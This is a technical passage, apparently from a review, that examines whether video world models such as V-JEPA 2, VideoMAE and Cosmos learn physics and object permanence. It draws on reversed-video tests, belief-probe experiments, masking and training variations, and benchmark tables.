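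On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise score rose for the upside-down and reversed videos but not for the left-right flips, as it should for a model that had learned gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, the score rose for the left-right flips but not for the other two. Hu and colleagues argue that the IntPhys result challenges earlier claims that V-JEPA understands physical scenes. This seems right, because no law of physics distinguishes left from right in these scenes, so the score must have responded to something else. IntPhys is also the test set on which V-JEPA achieved its near-perfect 98%.

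The GRASP result is encouraging but could have other explanations. V-JEPA learned from videos in which the floor is almost always at the bottom, so an upside-down scene is unfamiliar even if nothing in it moves. Reversal avoids this because each frame stays the right way up. But a reversed fall is implausible only if the video shows where the motion starts, such as a ball leaping off the floor without a push. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, and the researchers are still extending the test to other models and to people.

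### A bouncing ball that loses energy

In simulations, researchers can vary how irreversible an event is. *Temporal Reversal Asymmetry*, a short ICLR 2026 paper, compared four video models' prediction loss on forward and reversed versions of 380 physics simulations. The simulations differed in how much energy the motion lost through bounces or damping. The coefficient of restitution measures bounciness as the fraction of its speed that a ball keeps at each bounce.

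For V-JEPA 2, the difference between the two losses was close to zero when the process was reversible. It grew as more energy was lost and peaked at a restitution of 0.5 and a damping of 2.0. When still more energy was lost, the difference fell back towards zero because the motion stopped too quickly. The paper concludes that V-JEPA 2 has learned to recognise irreversible processes by how they look. VideoMAEv2 showed the opposite asymmetry, with a higher loss on the forward videos, while MVD and Hiera showed almost none.

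A simpler explanation, based on how much motion the model has to predict, fits V-JEPA 2's results equally well. A ball that loses energy moves most at the start of the forward video and most at the end of the reversed one. If the prediction loss comes from predicting later frames from earlier ones, the model has to predict the fast motion in the reversed video, and V-JEPA 2's error tends to rise with motion. If the ball loses no energy, both halves of the video contain similar amounts of motion. If it stops almost at once, nearly the whole video is still in either direction. In both of these cases, the forward and reversed videos should have about the same prediction loss, and they did.

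Videos in which motion stops quickly are among the least physically reversible, because in reverse a ball at rest suddenly starts to move without a cause. A model of physics should make a large error at that moment. V-JEPA 2 may do so, and averaging over a mostly motionless video may hide the error, but the published result is also what one would expect from a model that has learned nothing about energy. This simpler explanation doesn't account for VideoMAEv2's opposite result, so the models do seem to differ. Researchers could test whether the difference concerns physics by comparing a ball that speeds up down a slope with one that speeds up in the same way on a level floor.

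### Reversed video and video generators

In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on 13 open text-to-video diffusion models, using 1,232 real videos. They added the same random noise to the forward and reversed versions of each video and measured each model's error in identifying the noise. A higher error means, roughly, that the model assigns the video a lower probability. The table gives the percentage of videos for which the reversed version had the higher error, along with people's accuracy at picking the reversed version. The average weights the four groups equally.

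| | Everyday scenes | Physics | Human actions | Animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.6 | 91.7 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 79.1 |
| LTX-Video (2 billion parameters) | 58.6 | 57.6 | 54.3 | 65.0 | 58.9 |
| Wan2.2 (14 billion) | 36.8 | 77.3 | 66.2 | 36.5 | 54.2 |
| HunyuanVideo (13 billion) | 25.8 | 64.4 | 86.5 | 31.5 | 52.1 |

HunyuanVideo's average is near chance, but as in the experiment with the ball and the platform, it combines strong tendencies in opposite directions. The model favoured the forward version in 86.5% of the human actions but in only 25.8% of the everyday scenes. Xie and colleagues suggest that models below 50% have learned local smoothness without learning which way time runs. That could explain a score near 50%, but hardly one as low as 25.8%. Something in the everyday clips must make the reversed versions consistently easier for this generator, and it is unlikely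 to be physics.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether reversal is easier to detect when a video shows a cause and its effect. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, separated videos with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer shattering a vase, from those without, such as a car driving along a road. People correctly identified the reversed version in 85.1% of the first group and 76.4% of the second, a difference of 8.7 points. Among the generators, the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 had the largest difference, 5.9 points (54.8% and 48.9%). LTX-Video, which had the best average, showed no difference. Xie and colleagues conclude that a model can detect the direction of time without understanding causes.

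LTX-Video's result supports that conclusion, but Wan2.1's is weak evidence that any generator does understand causes. Xie and colleagues checked that the two groups of videos contain similar amounts of motion, to rule out motion alone as the explanation for the difference. But reversing a video turns slowing down into speeding up without changing the amount of motion, and the researchers did not match the groups for changes in speed. A vase that shatters comes to rest, while a cruising car keeps a steady speed, so the two videos differ in this as well as in whether they show a cause.

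Their combined ranking of the 13 generators does agree fairly well with human judgement. Forty people compared the generators' videos and chose the ones with more plausible causes and effects, and the rank correlation between these choices and the combined ranking was 0.67. The ranking correlated almost as strongly with the number of parameters (0.66), so part of the agreement may reflect that larger generators do better on both tests.

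## What a predictor keeps of a hidden object

When Bardes and colleagues introduced V-JEPA, they trained a diffusion model to turn the predictor's output for masked regions into pictures. They wrote that some of the pictures showed "an understanding of object-permanence" because objects stayed consistent after something had partly hidden them. This is weak evidence, since part of each object remained in view and the researchers judged a few examples by eye. Later surprise scores cover far more videos, but they average over a whole window, so they don't show whether the predictor had retained the hidden object.

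In October 2026, Xie and Alanwar tested this more directly with what they call a belief probe. It compares the predictor's output for a hidden region with the encoder's features for two versions of that region, one with an object and one without. Despite its name, the probe uses no trained classifier.

### Two versions of one scene

A program renders a ball moving along a straight row, with up to four rectangles drifting above it. Each scene has two versions with identical pixels up to a chosen frame. After that frame, the ball continues along the row in one version and has vanished in the other.

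The encoder receives about four seconds of video, starting half a second before the versions diverge. From the moment they diverge, the program drops every tubelet along the ball's path. The remaining tubelets are the same in both versions, so the predictor makes a single prediction for the missing ones. The encoder then processes each complete version to produce reference features. If the prediction is closer to the features of the version with the ball, the scene counts as "present".

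The ball is out of view because of a gap in the input, not because something covers it. Nothing physical in the scene would make it disappear, so a predictor with object permanence should always predict that it is still there.

A tubelet spans two frames, so there is one decision every 0.27 seconds at the frame rate used. Each decision uses only the tubelets around the ball's expected position. Four ball sizes, three numbers of rectangles and five random seeds give 60 scenes. The result for each moment is the percentage of scenes in which the ball counts as present. In a second condition, the ball stops just before the program hides it, so the predictor doesn't have to compute a new position for it.

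Xie and Alanwar also measure how far the prediction leans towards one version or the other, using the signed distance

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

Here ẑ is the prediction, and z_present and z_absent are the encoder's features for the two versions. The score e is 1 when the prediction exactly matches the version with the ball, −1 when it exactly matches the empty version, and 0 when it is equally far from both. For example, if the prediction is 5 units from the empty version and 6 from the version with the ball, and the two versions are 4 units apart, then e = (5 − 6)/4 = −0.25, and the ball counts as absent.

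Random guessing would score 50%, but a predictor with no memory would probably fill the gap with background and score close to 0%, so the experiment needs other comparisons. In one control, the same tubelets are dropped from a video that never contained a ball. In another, a ball on the same row leaves the picture when the gap begins, which tests whether the predictor expects a ball in this particular place or just somewhere. A third comparison replaces the prediction with a copy of the encoder's features from the last visible moment.

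### Moving, stationary and boxed balls

The released V-JEPA 2 encoders come in three sizes, ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, with roughly 300 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the ball counted as present with ViT-H, by seconds since it was last visible.

| Ball | Condition | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
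| Moving | V-JEPA 2's prediction | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving | Ball never drawn | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving | Ball left the picture | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving | Copy of the last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 | 8 |
| Stationary | V-JEPA 2's prediction | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
| Stationary | Ball never drawn | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Stationary | Copy of the last view | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 | 100 |

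The moving ball is present in the predictions for 92% of scenes at first and for none one step later. Difficulty extrapolating motion probably doesn't explain the loss, because the ball moves only about 6 pixels in 0.27 seconds, less than half the width of a tubelet, and copying the last view still gives the right answer in every scene. When Xie and Alanwar added a third version, with the ball stopped where it was last visible, the prediction was still closest to the empty version in 60 to 97% of cases from 0.8 seconds on, so the predictor usually isn't just putting the ball in the wrong place.

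ViT-H does better with a stationary ball. From 0.53 seconds on, the ball is present in 41% of scenes on average, compared with at most 7% when there was never a ball. This shows some memory of the ball, but much less than the 97% from copying the last view. The 100% at the start overstates that memory, because the figure is 67% even when the program never drew a ball.

A larger network doesn't help. ViT-g loses the moving ball almost as quickly, dropping from 98% to 17% in one step, and averages only 13% for the stationary ball. The ball's size also makes little difference. A higher frame rate lets ViT-H keep the ball slightly longer. At 30 frames per second, the moving ball is still present in half of the scenes after 0.27 seconds, but in only 5% after 0.33 seconds.

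In the next scenes, an opaque box closes over the ball, then either stays put or moves along the row, and later opens. The encoder can process the box like any other object, but the program hides the inside from the moment the box opens. When the box had moved, ViT-H's prediction contained the ball in 5% of scenes after 0.53 seconds, 2% after 1.07 seconds and none after two seconds or more. When the box had stayed put, the prediction contained the ball in 3 to 17% of scenes.

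*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes tracking a hidden object in a moving container as a more demanding form of permanence, in which the object's location has to be recomputed as the container moves. But V-JEPA 2 hardly ever predicts the ball in the stationary box either, so its difficulty must start before the location needs recomputing.

### The gap between encoder and predictor

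The encoder's features do contain the missing information. Xie and Alanwar trained a linear probe on the features of a closed, moving box, and it predicted whether the ball was inside with 91 to 100% accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds after the box closed. When the ball was in view, a probe detected it every time, even at a radius of only 4 pixels.

The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so the features of the box at three seconds can draw directly on the frames where the ball went in, without a running record of the ball. But the predictor works from features of the same kind, so it seems to have had access to the information and made little use of it.

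This comparison isn't quite fair, because a trained probe can find information that a simple distance between features would miss. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) examined models that generate human movement from text. The inner layers seemed to contain information about balance and flight that was missing from the models' own estimate of the finished movement, but the difference almost disappeared when Ghorbani tuned every readout the same way.

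Xie and Alanwar ran two checks of this kind. First, they applied a probe trained to detect the ball in the encoder's features, unchanged, to the predictor's output for the opened box. It detected a ball in 2% of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none after that, so the gap remains when both networks get the same probe. They then trained a new probe on the predictor's output, and it distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from the control scenes 99 to 100% of the time.

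The second result complicates the claim that the predictor loses the information. The predictor's output clearly depends on what happened earlier in the clip, but that information isn't in the features the encoder uses for a visible ball. The new probe may also have detected something other than the box's contents. In the control scenes, the ball either never appeared or was at the edge of the picture when the box closed, so a probe could succeed by detecting where a ball was last visible. The experiment does establish that the output rarely looks like a box with a ball in it. A surprise score, or anything else that uses the output as a forecast, would therefore usually treat the box as empty.

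If the predictor has the evidence but fails to use it, giving the predictor another way to draw on earlier frames should help. *HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a small trainable memory to a frozen V-JEPA 2. The memory stores features from earlier in the clip and feeds them back into the predictor. Accuracy on the main set of IntPhys 2 rose from 52.57% to 54.35%, a gain of nine pairs out of 506. This small gain gives the idea little support, though IntPhys 2 is also difficult in other ways.

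### The trace that survives

The loss is more gradual than the drop from 92% to 0% suggests. Each scene is decided by whether its signed distance is above or below zero, and the value for the moving ball falls only from +0.014 to −0.030 over the same step. At 0.27 seconds, the value for videos without a ball is −0.094. The prediction for the moving ball is therefore closer to the empty version, but by less than it would be if there had never been a ball. This difference persists at every step up to 3.47 seconds.

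The signed distance is a poor measure of how much of the ball survives, because unrelated errors push it towards zero. Suppose that the features of the empty version are (0, 0), those of the version with the ball are (1, 1), and the prediction is (2, 0). The prediction is 2 units from each version, so e = 0, even though its two entries add up to the same total as those of the version with the ball. The researchers therefore also projected the prediction onto the line between the two versions:

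α = ⟨ẑ − z_absent, z_present − z_absent⟩ / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

The angle brackets mean the dot product, and the double bars without a subscript mean straight-line distance. An α of 0 corresponds to the empty version and an α of 1 to the version with the ball. In the example, α = (2 × 1 + 0 × 1)/2 = 1, because the errors in the two entries are together at right angles to the line and cancel out in the dot product.

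For the moving ball at 0.53 seconds, α is 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the control, in which the program never drew a ball, and 0.87 for the copy of the last view. The prediction is 0.29 above the control and the copy is 0.73 above it, so the prediction retains about 40% of what the copy does. This trace fades slowly, and α is still 0.33 after 2.93 seconds. When the ball has left the picture, α stays between 0.15 and 0.19, so the trace isn't a general expectation that there is a ball somewhere.

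The trace of the ball in a closed box is weaker and fades faster. After 0.53 seconds it is 41% of what a copy of the closed box's features retains, and after 2.93 seconds it is 14%.

An α of 0.43 does not mean a 43% chance that the ball is there. V-JEPA is trained to predict the median, so if a feature had only one entry, the prediction for a 43% chance of a ball would be the same as for no ball. Real features have many entries that can behave differently, and nobody has yet worked out how to convert α to a probability. Xie and Alanwar suggest testing the measures on a predictor whose correct probabilities are known.

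I would give the decisions more weight than the trace in judging whether the predictor *uses* what it keeps of the hidden object, because the decisions reflect what its output most resembles.

### Filling in from the neighbours

One experiment suggests how the predictor arrives at an empty row. It left the last four frames of the row visible, so the ball was in view before and after the gap. ViT-H's prediction for the time in between barely changed. From 0.27 to 2.67 seconds, the ball was present in at most 18% of scenes, as it had been without the extra frames. The extra frames had an effect only at the last hidden step, right before the ball reappeared, where the figure rose from 0 to 15%.

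Xie and Alanwar conclude that the predictor fills in locally. At every moment, the visible tubelets above and below the gap show background, so the predictor can extend that background across the gap without using the past. V-JEPA's tube masks may encourage this, because they leave part of the picture visible at every moment. Filling in from the same instant can work well. *PhiJEPA* (2026) tested the predictors of several still-image models on partly covered pictures and found that the predictors restored the features of the covered areas better than copying from the nearest visible area did.

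If this explanation is right, removing most of the neighbours should force the predictor to use the past. The belief probe normally leaves most of the picture visible, whereas V-JEPA's training hides about 90% of it. The researchers therefore masked a block in every frame, let the ball roll towards it in full view for 2.1 seconds, and then hid a random 90% of everything else. ViT-H kept the ball for 1.1 seconds after it entered the block. During that time the ball counted as present in 87 to 100% of scenes, and the share then fell to 27%. In scenes without a ball, one counted as present 70% of the time at first and about 2% afterwards. With the same block but the rest of the picture visible, the share for scenes with a ball fell to 52% after one step and 30% after two.

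So the rapid loss of the moving ball isn't a fixed limit of ViT-H's memory. The predictor has fewer neighbours to fill in from, and the input also looks more like what it received in training, so either change could explain the improvement. Neither explains why ViT-L and ViT-g didn't improve and still lost the ball after one step. Xie and Alanwar treat local filling as a hypothesis, partly because retraining with the same kind of mask can produce a longer memory.

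The result may help explain V-JEPA 2's success on IntPhys. That test hides the later frames completely, so the predictor can't use neighbouring parts of the same frame. ViT-H, the only size that kept the ball when most of the picture was hidden, was also the only one that did well on IntPhys in Xie and Alanwar's set-up. It scored 84.2%, compared with 61.4% for ViT-L and 54.2% for ViT-g. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence.

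### VideoMAE and Cosmos

For VideoMAE, the program drops the same tubelets and compares the reconstructed pixels with those of each version. VideoMAE's training normalises each patch, which removes the colour of a uniform patch, so a uniform prediction matches a plain ball even if the model has retained nothing. The program counted a plain ball as present in 73 to 100% of scenes where it had never been visible, so Xie and Alanwar used a ball with a checked pattern.

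The large VideoMAE reconstructed the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds and the smallest ones not at all. Over all sizes, the ball was present in 35% of scenes at first, 27% one step later and 3% after that. With the same checked ball, V-JEPA 2 started at 83%, fell to 5% and then rose to 12%. VideoMAE's memory is clearly poor, but these figures give little reason to think that models that predict features retain a moving ball for longer than models that predict pixels.

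Cosmos needs a different test because it predicts tokens in order. The program shows the model a ball entering a box, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to two endings, one in which the box opens with the ball inside and one in which it opens empty. The program scores only the first chunk of tokens that differs between the endings, because the model predicts later chunks after seeing whether the ball is there. The score is the difference in log-probability, in nats. The program then subtracts the same difference for a control scene, because tokens that show a ball are harder to predict than tokens that show a plain box.

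| Box | Hidden for | Compared with a box that never held a ball (nats) | Compared with a ball that left the picture (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

Cosmos retains the ball's location when the box is stationary but seems to lose it when the box moves, although the first control suggested that it retained the location in both cases. The stricter comparison is with a ball that left the picture. For the moving box, such a ball raises the probability of a ball in the box at least as much as one that went inside, so Cosmos seems to predict a ball somewhere in the scene without tracking it in the box. For the stationary box, a ball that went inside raised the probability more than one that left the picture in 97% of scenes after 1.07 seconds and in 87%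 after 2.13 seconds.

This result is better than V-JEPA 2's with a stationary box, and it is consistent with Cosmos's training to predict the future from the past. It doesn't establish that this training is the reason, because the models also differ in their data, size and scoring method. The test used only 30 scenes per condition, at a lower resolution than Cosmos had in training. The researchers also have no explanation for the −10.3, which means that Cosmos rated the ball as less likely to be in the box after it had gone in than after it had left the picture.

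### A coin in a real hand

All of these scenes come from one renderer, which draws a ball on a single row at a single speed. With 60 scenes per point, a figure near 50% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so the moment at which a ball is lost is approximate. The probe did not cover V-JEPA 2-AC (the predictor for robots) or V-JEPA 2.1. The closest evidence on V-JEPA 2.1 comes from the amodal segmentation tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which its released predictor seldom completed partly hidden objects.

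To get closer to real footage, Xie and Alanwar searched videos for hands that close and open again, and made three versions of each clip. In the first, a coin pasted onto the open palm is there when the hand closes and again when it reopens. In the second, the coin disappears 0.8 seconds before the hand closes. The third has no coin. The program hides the hand from the moment it reopens, and the predictor has to fill it in.

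On clips from filmed magic tricks, the released ViT-H's prediction was closer to a hand with a coin in 36% of cases when the coin was in the hand, 42% when it had been taken away and 33% when there had never been one. The prediction evidently doesn't depend on whether the hand closed over a coin, although the test used only 39 clips, of which 24 had a version with the coin taken away.

This failure comes partly from the encoder. A linear probe on the encoder's features detected the coin with 75 to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56 to 59% once the hand had closed, where chance is 50%. So even the weakest claim about a model of physics, that the information is readable from the features, barely holds for the coin. The experiment doesn't show why a hand is harder than a box, but one possibility is that a rendered box keeps the same shape and appearance, while a closing hand changes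 both.

The coins are still added digitally, and nobody has yet run the two-version test on real footage of objects going out of sight. Suitable videos exist, including filmed cup games in which an object is hidden under one of several moving cups. But the belief probe also needs a matching version of each video without the object, which is easy to render but much harder to film.

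## Whether different masks and data repair the failure

V-JEPA 2's predictor may lose hidden objects because its architecture can't do better, or because its training did little to reward keeping track of them. To find out which, Xie and Alanwar trained it further with several kinds of masks and videos, then repeated the test with the belief probe.

### Why the masks span the whole clip

Bardes and colleagues chose V-JEPA's masks by running 26 small training experiments and testing how well a probe could classify actions. Masks that covered little of the picture, or only part of the clip's duration, gave worse features. They concluded that such masks make the prediction task trivial, so they used large masks that run through every frame.

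The shape of the mask also matters. In a comparison that used larger models, V-JEPA reached 67.4% accuracy on Something-Something with its usual large blocks, but only 46.4% with small scattered patches, each hidden in every frame. VideoMAE trains with scattered patches of this kind, so a mask that works for predicting pixels can work badly for predicting features. The prediction target mattered far less than the mask on this dataset. When Bardes and colleagues kept the large blocks but trained the model to predict pixels instead of features, accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 66.0%, though it fell by about five points on Kinetics.

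Hiding the same area in every frame is supposed to prevent the network copying from neighbouring frames, but the benefit isn't always large. For a model that processes many frames as one large picture, *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (2026) reports an improvement of about 1% over hiding patches independently in each frame.

None of these experiments measured memory for hidden objects, and training for that memory may conflict with training for action recognition. Expecting a hidden cup to be where it was a second ago is a kind of copying from earlier frames, so a mask that makes copying easy could help a model learn object permanence while making it worse at recognising actions.

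### More training with tube masks

The simplest change is to continue training with tube masks on other videos. Xie and Alanwar did this with ViT-L, the smallest released V-JEPA 2, training both the encoder and the predictor for 16,000 steps. Two runs used videos of people and robots handling objects, and a third used 2,435 humorous and creative clips like those found online. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the ball counted as present, by seconds since it was last visible. It also includes two models trained with masks that begin partway through the clip.

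| Model | Moving, 0.27 s | Moving, 0.80 s | Moving, 1.33 s | Stationary, 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L as released | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| ViT-L, tube masks, object handling (run 1) | 97 | 90 | 52 | 28 |
| ViT-L, tube masks, object handling (run 2) | 100 | 82 | 48 | 37 |
| ViT-L, tube masks, internet-style clips | 93 | 90 | 80 | 15 |
| ViT-L, mixture with partial masks | 98 | 32 | 15 | 100 |
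| ViT-H as released | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| ViT-H, mixture with partial masks | 95 | 63 | 37 | 100 |

After the extra training with tube masks, the moving ball stayed present in at least half of the scenes for 1.3 and 1.1 seconds in the two object-handling runs, and for 1.6 seconds in the third. The released model lost it after one step. So a network trained with tube masks and feature prediction can retain a moving object. It's less clear why Meta's original training didn't have this effect. Xie and Alanwar's recipe differed in clip length, the share of the picture hidden and the number of clips, among other things, and they haven't tested these differences one at a time.

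The stationary ball was present in only 15 to 37% of scenes after about a second. This is odd, because it should be easier to retain when the predictor doesn't have to work out a new position. A possible explanation is that tube masks train the network on objects that move into a hidden area, but not on objects that become hidden without moving.

Tube masks alone don't explain the released model's failure, though, and the content of the training videos evidently matters too. Xie and Alanwar also trained three ViT-H predictors on rendered scenes of moving objects, one with tube masks, one with masks that hide a region from some moment on, and one with causal masks, which hide everything after a certain frame. All three retained a moving ball for 1.3 to 1.6 seconds and a stationary ball in at least 77% of scenes at every step. In these scenes, an object that enters a hidden region keeps going,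 so training with any of the three masks rewards the predictor for continuing the motion.

### Masks that begin partway through

A mask that starts partway through a clip trains the network to predict a region that was visible earlier, which tube masks don't do. Xie and Alanwar used such masks for half of the training batches and causal or tube masks for the rest. They trained only ViT-H's predictor, for 20,000 steps on 59,000 clips of people and robots handling objects.

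The predictor then retained a stationary ball for about 3.5 seconds, until the test ended, and a moving one for 1.1 seconds. But it often put the moving ball in the wrong place. In the three-way comparison that includes a stopped ball, the prediction after 0.8 seconds was closest to the stopped ball in 77% of scenes and to the moving ball in 18%. After training with a similar mixture, ViT-L's prediction was closest to the stopped ball in 82% of scenes. With tube masks alone, the moving ball was the most common match in two of the three runs.

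Predicting that a hidden object will stay still is sensible for this footage, because most things in a kitchen stay where someone left them. The physics is half right, since the predicted object continues to exist but stops moving the moment it disappears from view.

### Three thousand steps with boxes

Neither change helped much when the ball was inside a closed, moving box. Xie and Alanwar therefore rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box, misses it, leaves the picture or never appears. In most batches, the mask covered the inside of the box after it opened, so the predictor had to fill in the contents. They trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps.

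After this training, ViT-H's prediction contained the ball in 100% of scenes when a moving box opened, even after 2.93 seconds, compared with at most 5% before. The prediction still never contained a ball when the ball had left the picture or the box had never held one, so the predictor hadn't just learned to put a ball in every box.

The training and the test used the same renderer, so a perfect score isn't surprising. The only departure from that renderer was real footage placed behind the box, which lowered the score to between 97% and 85%, depending on how long the box had been closed. The training still shows that V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder supplies enough information for the task and that a predictor of the same design can use it.

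Xie and Alanwar describe what the predictor learned as a prior, an assumption it brings to the evidence. They base this on the test that leaves the row visible in the last four frames. If the row is empty in those frames, the ball must have disappeared at some point. When the row is shown empty, the predictor trained with partial masks on natural video predicts a ball in 5% of scenes after 0.8 seconds of the gap, compared with 63% when the row isn't shown again. The predictor trained on boxes still predicts a ball in 65 to 100% of scenes up to 1.6 seconds into the gap.

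This evidence is weaker than it seems because the ball could have disappeared late in the gap, which lasts about three seconds. Predicting a ball during the first half therefore isn't necessarily a mistake. A model trained on real hands gives clearer evidence, since it predicted a ball in at least 80% of scenes throughout the gap, right up to the frames that show an empty row. Assuming that an object seen earlier is still there works for most objects, but a model that tracks the state of the world should drop that assumption when the evidence contradicts it.

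### Coins in real hands

The closed hand is harder because the released encoder itself loses most of the information about the coin. When the predictor alone was trained on clips that included hands with and without a coin, but none where the coin was taken away, it learned the shortcut that a hand that had held a coin would open to reveal one. On new clips, it predicted a coin in 75% of the hands that still held one and in 100% of those from which it had been removed.

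Xie and Alanwar then trained the encoder too and added clips in which the coin disappears before the hand closes, along with some of the rendered boxes. On eight new clips, both runs of the final recipe predicted a coin whenever there was one, and never when it had been removed or had never been there. On four clips from two people who weren't in the training videos, one run predicted 75% of the coins and the other 100%, again with no false positives. A probe's accuracy at detecting the coin from the features of the closed hand also rose, from at most 59% to between 74 and 85%.

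This test was small. Only five of the twelve clips had a version with the coin removed, and the hands stayed closed for at most 0.6 seconds. On 39 clips from magic performances, the model was poor at distinguishing hands that held a coin from hands that didn't. It predicted a coin in 56% of the hands that held one and in about 40% of those from which it had been removed.

The training also lowered accuracy on IntPhys, from 84.2% to 27.2% in one run and 30.6% in the other. Both scores are well below chance, so the possible videos now usually had a higher error than the impossible ones. Xie and Alanwar didn't measure how any of their training affected other abilities, such as action recognition or planning.

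### A better score without permanence

Training on boxes had the opposite effect on IntPhys, raising ViT-H's accuracy from 84.2% to 93.3% and that of ViT-g, the largest model, from 54.2% to 75.0%. These gains could be read as evidence that the model had learned object permanence and that the benchmark had detected it.

Xie and Alanwar tested this by removing the container masks and changing how the rendered objects behaved. The objects moved normally in one version, and nothing moved in another. In a third, the program redrew every object at a random position in each frame, so only the background persisted. They trained three predictors on each version. The table gives ViT-H's accuracy on IntPhys with a fixed context of two frames and with the lowest surprise over several context lengths. The last column comes from the belief probe.

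| Extra training | IntPhys, fixed context (%) | IntPhys, lowest surprise (%) | Moving ball present after 1.07 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 70.0 | 3 |
| Objects move normally | 94.3 | 93.3 | 88 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8 | 90.6 | 18 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7 | 91.0 | 58 |

Scenes without container masks did at least as well, so the boxes weren't responsible for the gain. Even scenes with objects that jump at random improved the score by 4.5 points under the first rule, nearly half of the full gain. That part may come from training on simple rendered scenes, which look more like IntPhys than ordinary video does, since random jumps can't teach a model that objects persist.

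The rest of the gain depends on the scoring rule. With a fixed context, still objects do as well as moving ones and jumping objects do about five points worse, so the benchmark seems to reward persistence in one place. With the lowest surprise, still and jumping objects score about the same and moving ones lead by two or three points, so it seems to reward motion. The scoring rule also changes the result with natural video, where the mixture with partial masks lowers ViT-L's accuracy from 61.4% to 53.1% under the fixed-context rule but raises it from 45.0% to 63.1% under the lowest-surprise rule. Some of this may be specific to Xie and Alanwar's version of the lowest-surprise rule.

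The comparison also casts doubt on the belief probe. A predictor trained on objects that jump in every frame still registered the moving ball as present in 95% of scenes after half a second. Xie and Alanwar accept that, on this renderer, the probe can't distinguish learned persistence from a combination of familiarity with the scenes and a tendency to copy. The box test is more specific, because none of the three kinds of training without container masks led the predictor to place a ball in a closed box in more than 30% of scenes.

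The training with boxes made no difference on the harder IntPhys 2. Accuracy ranged from 51.2% to 54.2%, depending on the context length, compared with 52.8% to 54.0% before.

### Two actions from the same state

Recorded video also lacks the outcomes of actions that weren't taken, and masks can't supply them. If an agent always steps right at a doorway, a model can predict every recorded step without learning what a step to the left would do.

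Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, addressed this with Fork-JEPA, which builds on the small action-conditioned model LeWorldModel. They restored a simulator to a recorded state and ran it twice, once with the recorded action a and once with an alternative a′. Suppose that the outcome of an action is approximately

y(a) = u(s) + Ba

where u(s) depends only on the starting state s, and B describes the effect of the action. Subtracting one outcome from the other gives

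y(a) − y(a′) = B(a − a′)

Fork-JEPA's training compares the predicted difference between the two outcomes' features with the measured difference. The starting state's contribution cancels in the subtraction, leaving the effect of the action. Training also includes a "lookback" task, in which an extra network reconstructs the previous features from the current ones and the action. This discourages the encoder from giving similar features to different states.

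Wu and colleagues then adapted LeWorldModel's surprise test, which compares a jump to another place with a change of colour. They used 100 matched events in each of three simulated tasks. The table gives the error for the jump divided by the error for the colour change.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Fork-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Pushing a block | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 1.9 | 3.0 |

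Fork-JEPA's surprise is more specific to impossible motion in all three tasks, most clearly in the first. This partly addresses the problem Hristov and colleagues identified, that changes of colour can raise the error as much as changes in what happens. In the two-room task, a colour change still raised Fork-JEPA's error to about 60 times its normal level. The ratio between the jump error and the colour error improved because the jump raised the error to more than 400 times normal. Wu and colleagues don't report the surprise test for each addition separately, so the lookback task may account for some of the improvement.

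Better evidence that Fork-JEPA learned something physical comes from positions beside a wall, where a push in some directions has almost no effect. Wu and colleagues scored the predicted effects so that 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as predicting no movement. Fork-JEPA's median error was 0.14, compared with 0.99 for LeWorldModel and 0.48 for a formula that used the action but not the agent's position. Fork-JEPA must therefore use the position, and in effect it has learned that walls block movement.

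The kind of data mattered more than the amount. In a simulated world where the same action has different effects in four zones, 60% more ordinary data raised LeWorldModel's success at travelling between zones from 35% to 38%. Adding 1,024 pairs of alternative actions, about 0.5% more interaction with the simulator, raised it to 48%. But collecting these pairs requires a world that can be reset, which isn't possible with ordinary video. The experiments also didn't test whether the model remembers objects that go out of sight.

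### Permanence by design

Earlier researchers often built object permanence into the model instead of hoping it would emerge. ADEPT (Smith et al., 2019) keeps a probabilistic record of each object's state while the object is hidden. PLATO (Piloto et al., 2022) receives input already divided into objects and learns how they behave.

Riochet, Sivic and colleagues (2020), in *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos*, describe a system that comes close to a physics engine. A detector finds the objects in each frame, and a second network predicts where each will be next from its position, velocity and interactions with the others. When an object goes behind a screen and the detector no longer finds it, the system keeps the predicted position and carries on from there. Another network draws the outlines that should be visible, taking into account which object is in front.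 The system then looks for the object states that minimise

L = λ L_render + (1 − λ) L_physics

L_render measures how far the drawn outlines are from the detected ones, and L_physics measures how far the objects depart from their predicted motion. The weight λ balances the two. A video counts as implausible if its L is still high after this search.

The table shows error rates on IntPhys for impossible events that happen in view and behind a screen. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The baseline is an earlier model from the team that created IntPhys.

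| Property | Object-based system, visible / hidden (%) | Baseline, visible / hidden (%) | People, visible / hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 5 / 19 | 7 / 52 | 18 / 30 |
| Shape constancy | 11 / 31 | 11 / 52 | 22 / 29 |
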